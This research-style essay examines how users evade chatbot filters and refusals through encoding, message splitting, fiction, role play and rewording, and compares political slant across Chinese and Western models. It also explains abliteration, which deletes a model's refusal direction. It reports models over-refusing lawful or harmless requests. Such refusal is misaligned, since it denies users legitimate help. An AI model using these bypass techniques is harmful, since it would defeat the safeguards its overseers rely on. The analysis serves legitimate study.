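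The researchers read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose text the filter had masked before, to see what they did next. Many tried again by changing the spelling, using abbreviations or code words, writing numbers as words, or replacing letters with digits and symbols. The most common method was to spread the blocked text over several messages. One user who couldn't name another app gave the first part of its name in one message and the rest in the next. A filter that checked each message separately didn't block either part, but the other players could put them together.

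The filter's hash marks also showed users what it had caught, so they knew they needed a different spelling, and some tested several versions until one got through. A chatbot that deletes an answer gives similar feedback, but it doesn't show which word triggered the deletion.

Roblox says its filter uses AI, and Kaushik and Hasan saw it mask whole phrases in a way that a plain word list would not explain. So these users were getting past something more sophisticated than exact matching. The study doesn't show how often they succeeded, because the researchers chose people whom the filter had caught repeatedly. Kaushik and Hasan recommend string rules and regularly updated slang lists for altered spellings, and language models for harder cases. They also want the system to consider several messages together. That should be easier for a chatbot service, which normally sends the earlier conversation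 to the model with each new question.

### What the encoding leaves unchanged

An instruction to replace A with 4 contains no information about 1989 and no opinion about the Chinese government. The judgement in Hombert's decoded answer that the protests were "a pivotal and tragic moment in the fight for democracy" must therefore have come from the model or from web pages the app had retrieved. A model that has learned only the official account can encode that account just as easily, and the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times is equally slanted when digits replace some of its letters.

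Encoding can hide words from a filter. It may also interfere with a model's trained refusals, because developers mostly train models to refuse questions written in ordinary language. A coded question may be unlike anything in that training even though the model understands it.

Altered spelling can have only a small effect. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students try to make Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, break its rules. Encoding and related techniques succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations, or 9.4%, the lowest rate of the seven families of techniques they compared. Students who used no technique succeeded in 7 of 110, or 6.4%, and with so few successes the difference could be due to chance. A stronger model might be easier to get around this way because it could decode more of the messages, or it might recognise the request and refuse it.

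A second possible explanation for the coded DeepSeek answers is that the hosted model itself refuses such requests, and the unusual instruction made it less likely to refuse. Naseh and colleagues found that a downloaded copy of R1, with no outside filter, refused to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, and the hosted model may behave similarly. Under either explanation, a user would see the plain request fail and the coded one work.

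The screenshots that made the trick famous came only from the hosted app, so they don't show whether the encoding got past a filter or affected the model's own refusal. To find out, someone would need to send the plain and coded requests, several times each, to both the hosted service and a downloaded copy of the same model. If the downloaded copy answered both, the hosted service's filter was probably what blocked the plain request. If it refused the plain request but answered the coded one, the encoding must have affected the model's refusal.

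## Why do fiction and rewording get past a trained refusal?

A keyword filter works from a list, whereas a trained refusal is learned from examples. In post-training, the developer trains the model on requests paired with refusals, such as a question about Tiananmen Square followed by "I cannot discuss this". Each example adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely for that request and others like it. The examples don't specify which features of a request matter, so the model may learn to refuse because of the subject, the tone, or phrases that happen to appear in many of the examples.

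Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested how far trained refusals spread to harmless requests. They took requests from a refusal-training set, removed the harmful part of each and kept the rest of the wording. They then reworded these harmless requests in three steps, each moving further from the original. Before training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused about 4% of the harmless requests. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, it refused 71% in their original wording and 45% in the most reworded version. When only the refusals counted in training, rewording hardly helped, and the figures were 100% and 96%.

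The ordinary answers in the training mixture also mattered. The model refused 96% of school maths problems when the mixture included about 22,000 general examples, but only 1% when it instead included 248 harmless requests that shared wording with the refused ones. The general examples were apparently too unlike the refused requests for the model to learn from them where refusing should stop.

Fiction and rewording make a forbidden request look unlike the examples the model was trained to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) calls this "mismatched generalization", a term Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt introduced in 2023 for safety training that generalises worse than the model's abilities. Pretraining covers novels, film scripts, forum posts and school essays, while the refusal examples cover a much smaller range of text. As with a coded question, a model can therefore understand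 a request without having learned to refuse it.

Fiction may also work because post-training teaches models to write the stories and play the parts that users ask for, which can conflict with the training to refuse. In the test of Minerva-7B by Giarrusso and colleagues, the techniques students used most were roles, invented scenarios and innocent-sounding pretexts. As a group, these succeeded in 105 of 696 conversations (15.1%), compared with 6.4% when students used no technique. Many of those conversations combined several techniques, so the higher success rate can't be attributed to fiction alone.

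### Can developers close the gap?

A developer can add the missed wordings to the training examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that refusal training often missed reworded requests, but could teach models to refuse them when the training included such examples. The developer still has to anticipate the rewordings, much as a company with a keyword filter has to anticipate spellings.

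OpenAI has tried judging the answer instead of the request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how its o3 model answered one technical request in full and refused another that asked for exactly the same information. The refused version merely sounded more like a plan to cause harm. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward used in reinforcement learning to

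reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A very helpful answer that clearly breaks the rules earns 1 × 0 = 0, however innocent the request sounded. A cautious answer of some use might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues applied this method to subjects such as cybersecurity, not political history. If a company used it to enforce political rules, a fictional setting would presumably help users less, because the scoring would depend mainly on what the model wrote. The method could also make the model deflect more often, since a polite reply that points to official sources might get some credit for helpfulness, while a flat refusal would get little.

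### Three requests that people call fictional

If a model refuses to answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, the user could ask instead about an invented republic whose army clears students from a square, request a short story set in Beijing that June, or ask the model to answer as a retired soldier who was there. Any of these might get a reply, but the replies would be evidence of different things.

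Taxonomies designed for detection don't need all of these distinctions. Giarrusso and colleagues group stories and imagined scenarios under fictional framing, and list role play separately within the same family. These categories do help in recognising attempts to get around a refusal. Given the users' side of 91 successful conversations, GPT-5 identified 66% as attempts to break the rules without the taxonomy and 78% with it. But someone who wants to know whether an answer is true or slanted has to know whether the fiction changed the place, the events or the speaker.

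### An invented place changes the subject

The best evidence on invented places comes from a study published in September 2026. Liu and colleagues gave ten models 216 political requests in English on 18 topics, such as pensions, voter identification and online speech. All the requests were for lawful, nonviolent activities. Each had three versions, which differed only in the names of two cities and the words for the government. One version might concern Guangzhou and Wuhan, another Lyon and Marseille, and the third the invented towns of Riverton and Oakvale.

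The table shows how often the models refused.

| Models | China | Foreign country | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US-developed (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Naming China instead of a foreign country raised the Chinese-developed models' refusal rate by about 62 percentage points. Refusal rates were similar for fictional towns and real foreign cities, and a statistical test put the difference within ten points. So an invented place seems to avoid refusals mainly because it isn't China.

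In an example from Liu and colleagues, Kimi offered "a practical framework" when a user asked for help organising a lawful petition in Canada. When the request involved Chinese cities instead, Kimi wrote that citizens have the right to express their opinions "in accordance with the law" and pointed the user to official channels.

That reply is a deflection, but Liu and colleagues count deflections that give no help as refusals, along with blocks by the provider's own filter. The 86.1% is therefore the share of requests that got no help from the model or the service around it. Some of those requests may have been blocked by filters that match Chinese place names or "the Chinese government". But the two open-weight models also refused more when a request named China, which suggests that filters aren't the whole explanation.

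Refusal rates also varied widely between companies. Doubao refused 61% of the requests about foreign countries, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi each refused between 11% and 13%. When the requests named China, the rates ranged from 71% for Qwen to 99% for Doubao.

An answer about Riverton can still give the user adaptable advice on collecting signatures or running a meeting, but it won't explain what Chinese law allows or what has happened to petitioners in Guangzhou. The problem is worse for historical questions, because a massacre in an invented republic has no true death toll. The model could describe that massacre frankly and still give the official version when asked about Beijing, so avoiding the refusal this way doesn't test the model's bias.

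### What the models refused most

Half of the 216 requests were for help organising other people, for example in a strike, a boycott or a petition drive, and half were for help with research or writing done alone. The Chinese-developed models refused 59.7% of the organising requests and 32.6% of the requests for solo work, a difference of 27.1 points. Refusals were only 15 points higher for requests that opposed the government than for requests that supported it.

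Even when the activity supported official policy, refusals rose from 23.6% for solitary work to 53.7% for organising. Liu and colleagues compare this with earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors were more concerned about posts that could bring people together than about criticism itself.

As a check, the researchers added 12 requests about harmless community activities such as tree planting and outdoor yoga. Organising these raised refusals by only about 8 points, so the models were not simply avoiding group events. But the comparison covered only 12 requests and four Chinese-developed models, and one of the two statistical tests did not rule out chance. The effect also varied by model. Organising raised Doubao's refusal rate by 49 points but didn't raise DeepSeek's at all.

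The Chinese-developed models also refused 42% of requests to help one person, acting alone, write or research something opposing a government policy. Liu and colleagues checked whether the models had mistaken these requests for organising by asking them, in Chinese, to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled solitary criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time. Doubao refused to classify 62 of its 432 political items, 61 of which involved organising in China.

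At least three of the models could therefore tell the two kinds of request apart when asked, but they still refused some of the solitary ones. This would make sense if refusals spread from training examples to anything that looks similar. It could also be deliberate caution by companies that face penalties for allowing too much but not for refusing too much. The study's results don't show which explanation is right.

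### Refusing in English, deflecting in Chinese

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the Chinese-developed models. Organising raised refusals by about 29 points, almost the same as in English. The effect of naming China shrank from about 62 points to 18.

Part of the reason is that the models deflected in 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. In these answers, they referred the user to official channels or hedged so heavily that they gave only part of the help requested. Counting deflections as failures to help increases the effect of naming China to about 32 points in Chinese. That is still about half the effect in English, so deflection explains only part of the difference between the languages.

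Deflection makes it harder to tell whether a bypass has worked. Someone who rewords a refused question in Chinese and gets three polite paragraphs may think the model has stopped refusing, when it is still refusing less directly.

### How far the comparison goes

Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused this pattern. The models differ in their training data, design and company policies as well as in the laws their developers must follow, and researchers can't assign a model to a country at random. Changing only the place names shows that mentioning China affects how a given model responds, but not how the model came to respond that way.

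The US-developed models also refused more often when a request named China: 22.9% of the time, compared with almost never for the other places. Their refusal rate also rose by 14.5 points when a request involved organising. Their developers are not trying to protect the Chinese government, so something else must cause this weaker version of the pattern. One possibility is that the models treat a protest in China as riskier for participants.

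Other American results suggest the opposite. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how readily 19 models complied with requests involving ordinary political claims and with requests involving 50 factual claims critical of China, including that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. For ten of the models, compliance was less than ten percentage points lower on the claims about China. Claude Opus 5 complied more often on those claims (83%) than on the ordinary ones (70%). This test is less controlled than changing place names, because the two sets of claims differ in more than the country involved.

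Liu and colleagues' broader comparison of political requests for harmful help with non-political ones of similar severity was inconclusive. The Chinese-developed models refused 88.8% of the political requests and the US-developed ones 64.7%, while both groups refused nearly all the non-political ones. The gap between the groups was 18.4 points wider for political requests, but shuffling the country labels produced a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time, and leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini removed the difference. The evidence that Chinese-developed models react to the mention of China is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are unusually strict about politics in general.

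Software scored most of the answers. People scored a sample of 480 and put the Chinese-developed models' refusal rate at 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign countries, so the gap does not depend on the automated scoring.

### A story licenses invention

A short story set in Beijing in June 1989 is still about real events, but readers don't expect every detail to be true. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), which describes training a model to write novels, says that such a model must be able to invent events and create characters who lie or misunderstand. The developers started from a model without the usual assistant training, because that training can conflict with these skills. When asked for historical fiction, their model sometimes added real historical figures that the story didn't need. A reader who recognises a name might wrongly trust the events around it.

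Suppose a model's story has a nurse counting forty bodies in a hospital corridor. The reader can't tell from the story whether the number came from testimony in the training text or the model made it up because the scene needed one. A sympathetic portrait of the students also shows little about the model's slant, since stories about crackdowns usually have sympathetic victims.

Checking a story is difficult even when the source is at hand. *Hallucination or Creativity* (2026) examined stories that models wrote from scientific papers. Such a story may legitimately add a metaphor or an explanation. A simple check that flagged names missing from the source paper also flagged harmless abbreviations, and a language model used as a judge sometimes marked details as invented when they were in the paper. A story about 1989 would be harder to check because there is no single source to compare it with.

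There is also some evidence that invention and factual error are linked inside the model. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal components that contributed most to creative writing in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then replaced each component's output with its average value. Several of these replacements improved the model's accuracy on trivia questions more than replacing randomly chosen components did.

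Glazer and colleagues also measured how the models' internal activity differed between inventive and straightforward stories on the same prompts. Pushing a model toward the inventive pattern made its trivia answers less accurate, and pushing it the other way made them more accurate. This suggests that asking for imaginative writing could make factual errors more likely. However, they tested short trivia questions, not historical facts within stories, so the size of any such effect on a story about Tiananmen is unknown.

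### A role hides whose view it is

If a model playing a dissident writes that the army killed thousands of people, it may be stating something it would also say outside the role, or it may be writing what a dissident would say. The same doubt applies when it plays a party official and denies that anyone died. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes even the ordinary helpful assistant as a character the model plays. On that view, the model has no true voice for a bypass to release. We can still check whether the model gives the same account in different roles, and some roles do make its answers more accurate.

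In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and tested it on claims that people believed at the time but that we now know are false. To see whether role play changed what the model treated as true, they used a probe, a small program that estimates this from the model's internal activity. Prompting made the model identify itself as the character every time, but it hardly changed how the probe scored the character's false beliefs.

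The researchers also trained versions of the model on 300 answers written in character, then challenged what these versions claimed by saying that many experts disagreed. The versions stood by only 14% of the character's false beliefs, compared with 65% of true statements the character would also have accepted. They often withdrew a false claim without leaving the role.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, reports what looks like the opposite result. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B scripted conversations in which it appeared to have already made strange claims, for example about the spiritual power of chakras. Afterwards, the model's internal activity on questions about chakras had flipped, so the probe classified false answers as true. The probe's accuracy on those questions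 fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

This could be because Sturgeon and colleagues described a character and then tested separate statements, whereas Lampinen and colleagues used long conversations and asked about the topic the model had apparently just been defending. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the internal signal switched back and forth as the model took each side. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play rather than a lasting change in the model's knowledge.

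They also tested stories. After the model had apparently written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its internal signal for related questions barely changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious had more effect, but still much less than the conversations did. Writing about false events therefore seems to affect a model's later answers less than speaking as someone who believes in them. Neither study used censored political topics, so this may not hold for a model that has a trained refusal or recites an official account.

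We can't learn anything about DeepSeek's own slant from the hacker's exchange in the Daily Dot without at least comparing it with the model's output about Taiwan in a role with no political attitude, or with the opposite one.

### Rewording can bring its own slant

A user can also rephrase a question without any fiction. On a separate set of 144 requests for help with authoritarian measures such as press censorship, rewording got the Chinese-developed models to comply with 74.5% of the requests they had first refused in English. Rewording counted as successful whenever the model did what the user had asked. Models that refused more often were not harder to get past. These results are preliminary, and the rate could be quite different for historical questions.

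Some rewordings change what the model is likely to say. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how politically loaded wording affects the positions models express. Wording that favoured one side of an issue moved the models' answers toward that side by an average of 0.74 points on the study's scale, and wording that favoured the other side moved them 0.23 points the other way. The effects varied more between models and topics than between the three countries studied.

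Replacing "the June 1989 incident" with "the June 1989 massacre" may get past a refusal and also push the answer toward a more critical account, while choosing milder words to avoid a refusal may push it toward the official one. When Li replaced "Xi Jinping" with "China", the subject changed too, because a model can criticise a country's policies without saying anything about its leader.

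## What do models say once they stop refusing?

A user can put a plain question to a model altered to stop it refusing, so that no story or loaded word influences the answer. The China Media Project, which studies how the Chinese state manages news and opinion, did this in February 2025. It tested DeepSeek R1 in the app and on Hugging Face's servers, and ran a smaller "uncensored" version on its own computers.

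They wanted a subject that Chinese media may discuss, but only along approved lines, so they chose the earthquake that struck Wenchuan, in Sichuan province, on 12 May 2008. Thousands of children died when badly built schools collapsed. In some towns, older buildings stayed standing. People call these schools "tofu-dreg" buildings, after the crumbly waste from making tofu.

When asked in Chinese how many schoolchildren had died in them, R1 gave no number. It described the government's quick rescue work and its sorrow for the victims, and pointed the user to official channels for statistics. The reasoning R1 showed before its answer did include an official estimate of about 5,000 deaths, which international groups consider far too low. It also included the aim of not prompting "negative comments about the government".

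The "uncensored" copy answered much the same way. When the researchers asked it in Chinese how many people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese, it looked only for official data and found none, although pollsters in Taiwan measure this regularly. It then repeated the stock line that Taiwan has been part of China since ancient times.

The English answer did include a figure, 50 to 60%, but with warnings that the survey's wording and military tension at the time might have affected it. As a control, the researchers asked how many people in the UK identify as Scottish, and got a percentage with no such warnings.

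The model's answer on Taiwan included reasonable doubts about survey wording, but its answer on Scotland did not, which is a sign of slant. However, British censuses include a question on national identity, so a plain figure may have been easier to give for Scotland.

### Guidance as well as censorship

The China Media Project explains these answers with a term the Communist Party adopted after the 1989 crackdown, "public opinion guidance". Guidance includes deleting unwanted information, telling journalists which facts to stress, and drowning out bad news with approved stories. After the earthquake, Chinese reporters at first defied an order not to cover the disaster and interviewed parents at the collapsed schools. Within days the Party had regained control, and coverage turned to heroic rescues. The media were later told not to "look back" at the causes.

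R1's answer about Wenchuan resembled that later coverage. If training has taught a model this kind of guidance, removing its refusals takes away only one method of guidance.

In one of the project's tests, the researchers got R1 to discuss Xinjiang by naming its capital, Urumqi, instead. They asked about stereotypes of the city in French, English, Arabic and both Chinese scripts. R1 answered every time, but its answers leaned toward the government. The English, French and Arabic versions said that "heightened security" had made the city safe and prosperous, and the Chinese ones credited the government with social stability. In its reasoning for one French answer, R1 treated reports of ethnic conflict and surveillance as a stereotype spread by foreign media.

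These are only a few cases, which the researchers read by hand. The "uncensored" copy was also one of the small versions built on Qwen or Llama, so some of its slant may have come from Qwen. Language also had a large effect. In English, the full R1 cited Western sources on the earthquake and Taiwanese identity, and discussed criticism of the Chinese government.

### Four models, four kinds of answer

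A larger test from March 2026 shows how much models differ once they answer. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) gave four small open-weight models 16 prompts in Chinese on eight topics, including Tiananmen and Xinjiang. The prompts were accusatory or provocative, so a neutral question might get a milder reply. Human readers classified 128 answers, 32 from each model.

| Model | Accurate | Wrong facts | Propaganda | Evasive | Refused |
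|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3% | 22% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 0% | 34% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 88% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34% | 19% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The rows can add up to more than 100% because one answer could be both propaganda and wrong. Half of the answers came from copies of the models that Frank had edited in a way meant not to affect political answers. The edit made no difference, with 29 propaganda answers out of 64 in each half, so the table effectively covers 16 prompts per model, each answered twice.

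Qwen and DeepSeek refused hardly any questions, but their answers were almost never accurate. This is the clearest evidence that a model can answer a sensitive question and be no more informative than if it had refused. DeepSeek made its 7B version from a Qwen model, so the two are not independent examples.

GLM-4 is the exception. It comes from a Chinese company subject to the same rules as Alibaba and DeepSeek, but it answered accurately 88% of the time and refused the rest of the time. Getting past its refusals might well produce a fair account.

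That doesn't hold for all of Zhipu's models. GLM-Z1, which the company trained further to reason step by step, answered all 32 of Frank's political prompts accurately in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused some of the same subjects and slanted many of its other answers. Frank had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (Communist Party talking points that deny established facts). On the Chinese prompts, GLM-Z1 averaged 3.75 and GLM-4 averaged 1.08.

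Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was evasive in most of its answers, so a polite non-answer isn't peculiar to Chinese models either.

### Refusals fell and slant rose in the Qwen series

Frank also compared successive Qwen models on the 16 Chinese prompts. Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024, refused one of them (6.2%) and averaged 4.33 for slant. Qwen3-8B, from April 2025, refused four (25%) and averaged 4.83. Two Qwen3.5 models from February 2026 refused none and averaged 5.00, the highest possible score.

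Qwen3.5 refused the least of any model in the series but gave the most slanted answers, so refusal counts alone would make it look the most open. But the trend is based on very few prompts. The slant score had little room to rise because it was already near the top of the scale in 2024, and nobody has checked the 5.00 score against human ratings. Two of the answers counted as replies from the larger Qwen3.5 model were short scripts that also looked like refusals.

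Frank's own work shows that testing with only a handful of prompts can mislead. In a separate screen of 46 models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese topics 88 percentage points more often than matched Western ones when tested with eight prompts. With 32 prompts, the gap was 9 points. For one DeepSeek model, the gap fell from 75 points to slightly below zero.

All nine of Frank's open-weight models scored about 1, or neutral, on matched questions about Western events, including the shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in Ohio in 1970 and the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. This suggests that the models don't defend every government that has killed or imprisoned people, but the comparison is imperfect. The Western questions appear to have been in English, while the high scores came from questions in Chinese. The scale also measures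 closeness to the Chinese Communist Party's position, so an answer that excused the National Guard at Kent State could still have scored 1.

### The same shift in descriptions of images

In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (August 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues found a similar change in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They tested seven Chinese and two non-Chinese models. In the main test, they asked each model to describe 200 politically relevant images in Chinese and in English. Across all tests, they collected 21,708 responses.

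Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each response was a refusal and, separately, whether it advanced the government's official account. The table gives the results for four generations of Qwen, each with 2,412 responses.

| Model | Refused | Slanted toward the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

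Slant rose at every step, while refusals fell and then rose slightly. Four models are too few to establish a trend. They can be ordered by slant in 24 ways, and slant rises or falls throughout in two of them, so chance alone would produce a perfect trend about 8% of the time.

The models also differed in size, and the last had a new design. The newer ones wrote longer answers, and the typical length grew from 203 characters to about 800. A longer answer has more room for a slanted phrase, which could account for part of the rise. But the rates are probably too low overall, because the judge missed more than half of the slanted answers that human experts had identified in a sample.

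About three quarters of the slanted responses gave a sensitive subject a harmless label. One model described a picture of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a military parade, and another called a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre. A simple search for typical refusal phrases found 73% of the refusals but fewer than 5% of the slanted answers, which would also be hard to spot for a reader who didn't already know what the picture showed.

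The seven Chinese models slanted 18.4% of their responses to the more sensitive images and 3.5% of their responses to the less sensitive ones. The non-Chinese models slanted 5.9% and 0.4%, respectively. Yang and colleagues are confident about the direction of the difference between the two groups but not about its size, which was much smaller when GPT-5.5 was the judge. All nine models slanted more in Chinese than in English.

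Both series come from Alibaba, whose models are widely used. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Qwen has been downloaded more than 3 billion times and that companies including Airbnb and Uber use it.

### DeepSeek still refuses

Not every Chinese company follows Alibaba's pattern. In Aleph Alpha's benchmark, as Jarvis AI reports it, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. The six Chinese models gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92% for Mistral Small, a French model.

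These figures allow a rough estimate of how often DeepSeek's answers are balanced. If it refused two thirds of the questions, it answered at most one third. Assuming it is one of the six Chinese models, at least 17% of all its responses were balanced, which is about half of the answers it gave. Its answers could therefore be much fairer than its overall score suggests. But a model is likely to refuse the most sensitive questions first, so the answers it withheld might have been worse than those it gave.

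Aleph Alpha sells what it calls sovereign AI to governments and companies and presents itself as an alternative to Chinese suppliers, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise their faults. One of its own automated systems, probably its model, also scored the answers, and another judge might use a different threshold for "balanced".

### Chinese models that criticise the government

In October 2026, the testing company Vals AI reached a more mixed conclusion after asking Chinese, American and other models hundreds of free-response questions about China (Ozerov, 2026, *How pro-China are Chinese models?*). When asked in English whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said that the UN, journalists and human rights organisations had documented the violations extensively.

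Other Chinese models also criticised the government at times, and some non-Chinese models repeated its positions. On average, though, the results agree with the studies above. Apart from DeepSeek's latest model, recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. They favoured the government more in Chinese than in English, and this gap was much larger than it was for American models.

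Ozerov scores political lean from −1 to +1 and counts agreement with an official position as pro-China, whether or not the position is correct. A true statement can therefore raise the score.

How refusals are counted can also change the result considerably. Ozerov's charts let readers count a refusal as 0 or +1, or leave it out. Suppose a model refuses half the questions and averages +0.2 on the rest. Counting refusals as 0 gives a score of 0.1, and counting them as +1 gives 0.6. Only leaving them out gives 0.2, the average of the answers a user would read.

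Slant also appeared in tasks that didn't involve a political question. Some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, added wording that implied Taiwan is part of China. Models have no reason to refuse such tasks, so users can't rely on a refusal as a sign of slant.

### How much depends on the question

Estimates of how often Qwen models produce propaganda differ widely. Frank asked Qwen2.5-7B only provocative questions in Chinese and classed 94% of its answers as propaganda. Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a broader test of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, with 803 prompts in seven categories of values. Razzaq (2026), in *Nous Research Releases Arete-27B*, reports a propaganda rate of 22% for Qwen3.8-27B. Nous Research was promoting its own retrained version of the model, so it had an interest in finding a problem to fix. Even so, the difference in prompts probably explains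 more of the gap than any improvement in Qwen.

The language of the question can matter more than the country the model comes from. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026), a French commentator's newsletter, describes a test of Mistral Medium, another French model. In Chinese, the model denied in 69 of 70 answers that there were camps in Xinjiang. It never denied them in French or English, but there were only ten answers in those languages. American models denied the camps in 2 of 138 answers.

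Some of Mistral's denials were just the Chinese character for "no". Ozerov found that requiring a yes-or-no answer can change a model's lean substantially, so Mistral might have given a more qualified reply if asked for a full paragraph. Still, a European user who switched to Chinese would have got a worse answer from a European model.

The slant in American models is usually milder. Fortune (2026) reports that in the *Nature* study of American models, Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders than its English one 68.8% of the time. The figure would be about 50% if language made no difference. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found that 15 of 17 models took measurably different positions on Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. The problems were particularly severe in the Chinese models, some of which refused to answer at all or repeated the Party's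 account.

### Changing the country may not remove the slant

Many refusals disappear when a request names an invented town or a foreign city instead of a Chinese one, but the bias may remain. CEIAS asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to the Chinese Communist Party's positions in about a third of its answers, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Sometimes the answer left out the country in the question.

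Jarvis AI gives an example from Aleph Alpha's benchmark. Qwen 3.6 answered a question about censorship in the United States with a fairly balanced description at first, but ended by defending China's management of the internet as a source of stability and security. The think tank CEPA quotes a 2026 report by Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that DeepSeek left out key facts and added Chinese propaganda when it discussed Estonia's security.

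These results seem to conflict with Frank's neutral scores on Western events, but the questions were different. Frank asked about well-documented episodes such as Kent State, while CEIAS asked about rights and political opposition, on which China's government has general positions that a model can apply to any country. None of these studies asked about an invented republic, but such questions would probably be more like those from CEIAS, because the model would have no historical record to draw on.

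### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether answers obtained through encoding or fiction are as slanted as plain ones. A controlled study would ask the same model the same questions plainly and through each bypass, then score all the answers. Plain answers are slanted, so coded ones probably are too, but we don't know by how much, or whether a fictional setting weakens the slant.

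When a model refuses a question, there is no answer to compare with the one it gives after a bypass. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions without the bypass, and half of those answers are slanted. The bypass then gets answers to the other 60, of which 80% are slanted. The overall share of slanted answers rises from 50% to 68%, even if the bypass hasn't changed anything the model would have written, because the newly answered questions are more sensitive. To measure the effect of the bypass, researchers would have to compare answers to questions that the model answers both with and without it.

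The closest evidence involves other changes to how a question reaches the model, and the results differ. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical replies about human rights and China's political system however the testers phrased the questions. All three praised China's "whole-process people's democracy" as superior to Western systems. This suggests that rewording a question may not be enough to change a stock answer.

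Ozerov found that answers changed more. Models generally gave answers less favourable to China when told they were working for a company in the United States. The same was generally true of Chinese models run inside an agent harness, which is software that lets a model carry out a task in steps with tools such as a code editor. In the harness, models typically refused less often and gave official positions less often. A change of setting can therefore reduce slant as well as refusals, at least when the setting has nothing to do with Chinese politics.

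Yang and colleagues presented the same 52 subjects to models by name in text and as pictures. Naming the subjects led to refusals in 25.0% of responses and slant in 36.5%, compared with 1.4% and 9.8% for pictures. But the text prompt asked the model to introduce the subject, while the picture prompt asked only for a description, and a model that doesn't recognise a dissident's face can't give a slanted account of that person. The picture responses were less informative, with 94.4% leaving out or misstating expected facts, compared with 86.0% of the text responses.

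## Does deleting the refusal from a model change its slant?

The cleanest available test of whether slant depends on refusal is to edit an open-weight model's weights so that it stops refusing. Researchers can then ask the original and edited versions identically worded questions and compare their responses wherever both give an answer.

Testing whether deleting the refusal changes a model's slant requires two copies that differ only in that edit. The China Media Project's comparison doesn't meet this requirement, because it compared R1 with a smaller "uncensored" version.

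### How an editor finds the refusal

While a model processes a question, it represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Each layer updates this list. An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to properties of the text, such as its language or topic.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that corresponds to refusing. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at every layer and at several positions after the end of the instruction, and kept the direction that worked best at both stopping refusals when they removed it and causing refusals when they added it.

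"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" describes a direction in a model's internal activations, called the refusal direction, that controls whether the model refuses a request. Removing it led models to comply with many harmful instructions they had refused before, while one model with the direction added declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". The method worked in all 13 open-weight chat models tested, including versions of Qwen and Llama.

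To remove it, the editor takes each activation h and subtracts the part that lies along the refusal direction r:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

Here r has length 1, and the dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r. The editor can remove the part of h along r each time the model runs, or permanently change the weights so that no layer writes anything along r, which has the same effect. This weight edit is known as abliteration, and people often share the results as "uncensored" models. Arditi and colleagues could edit a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing.

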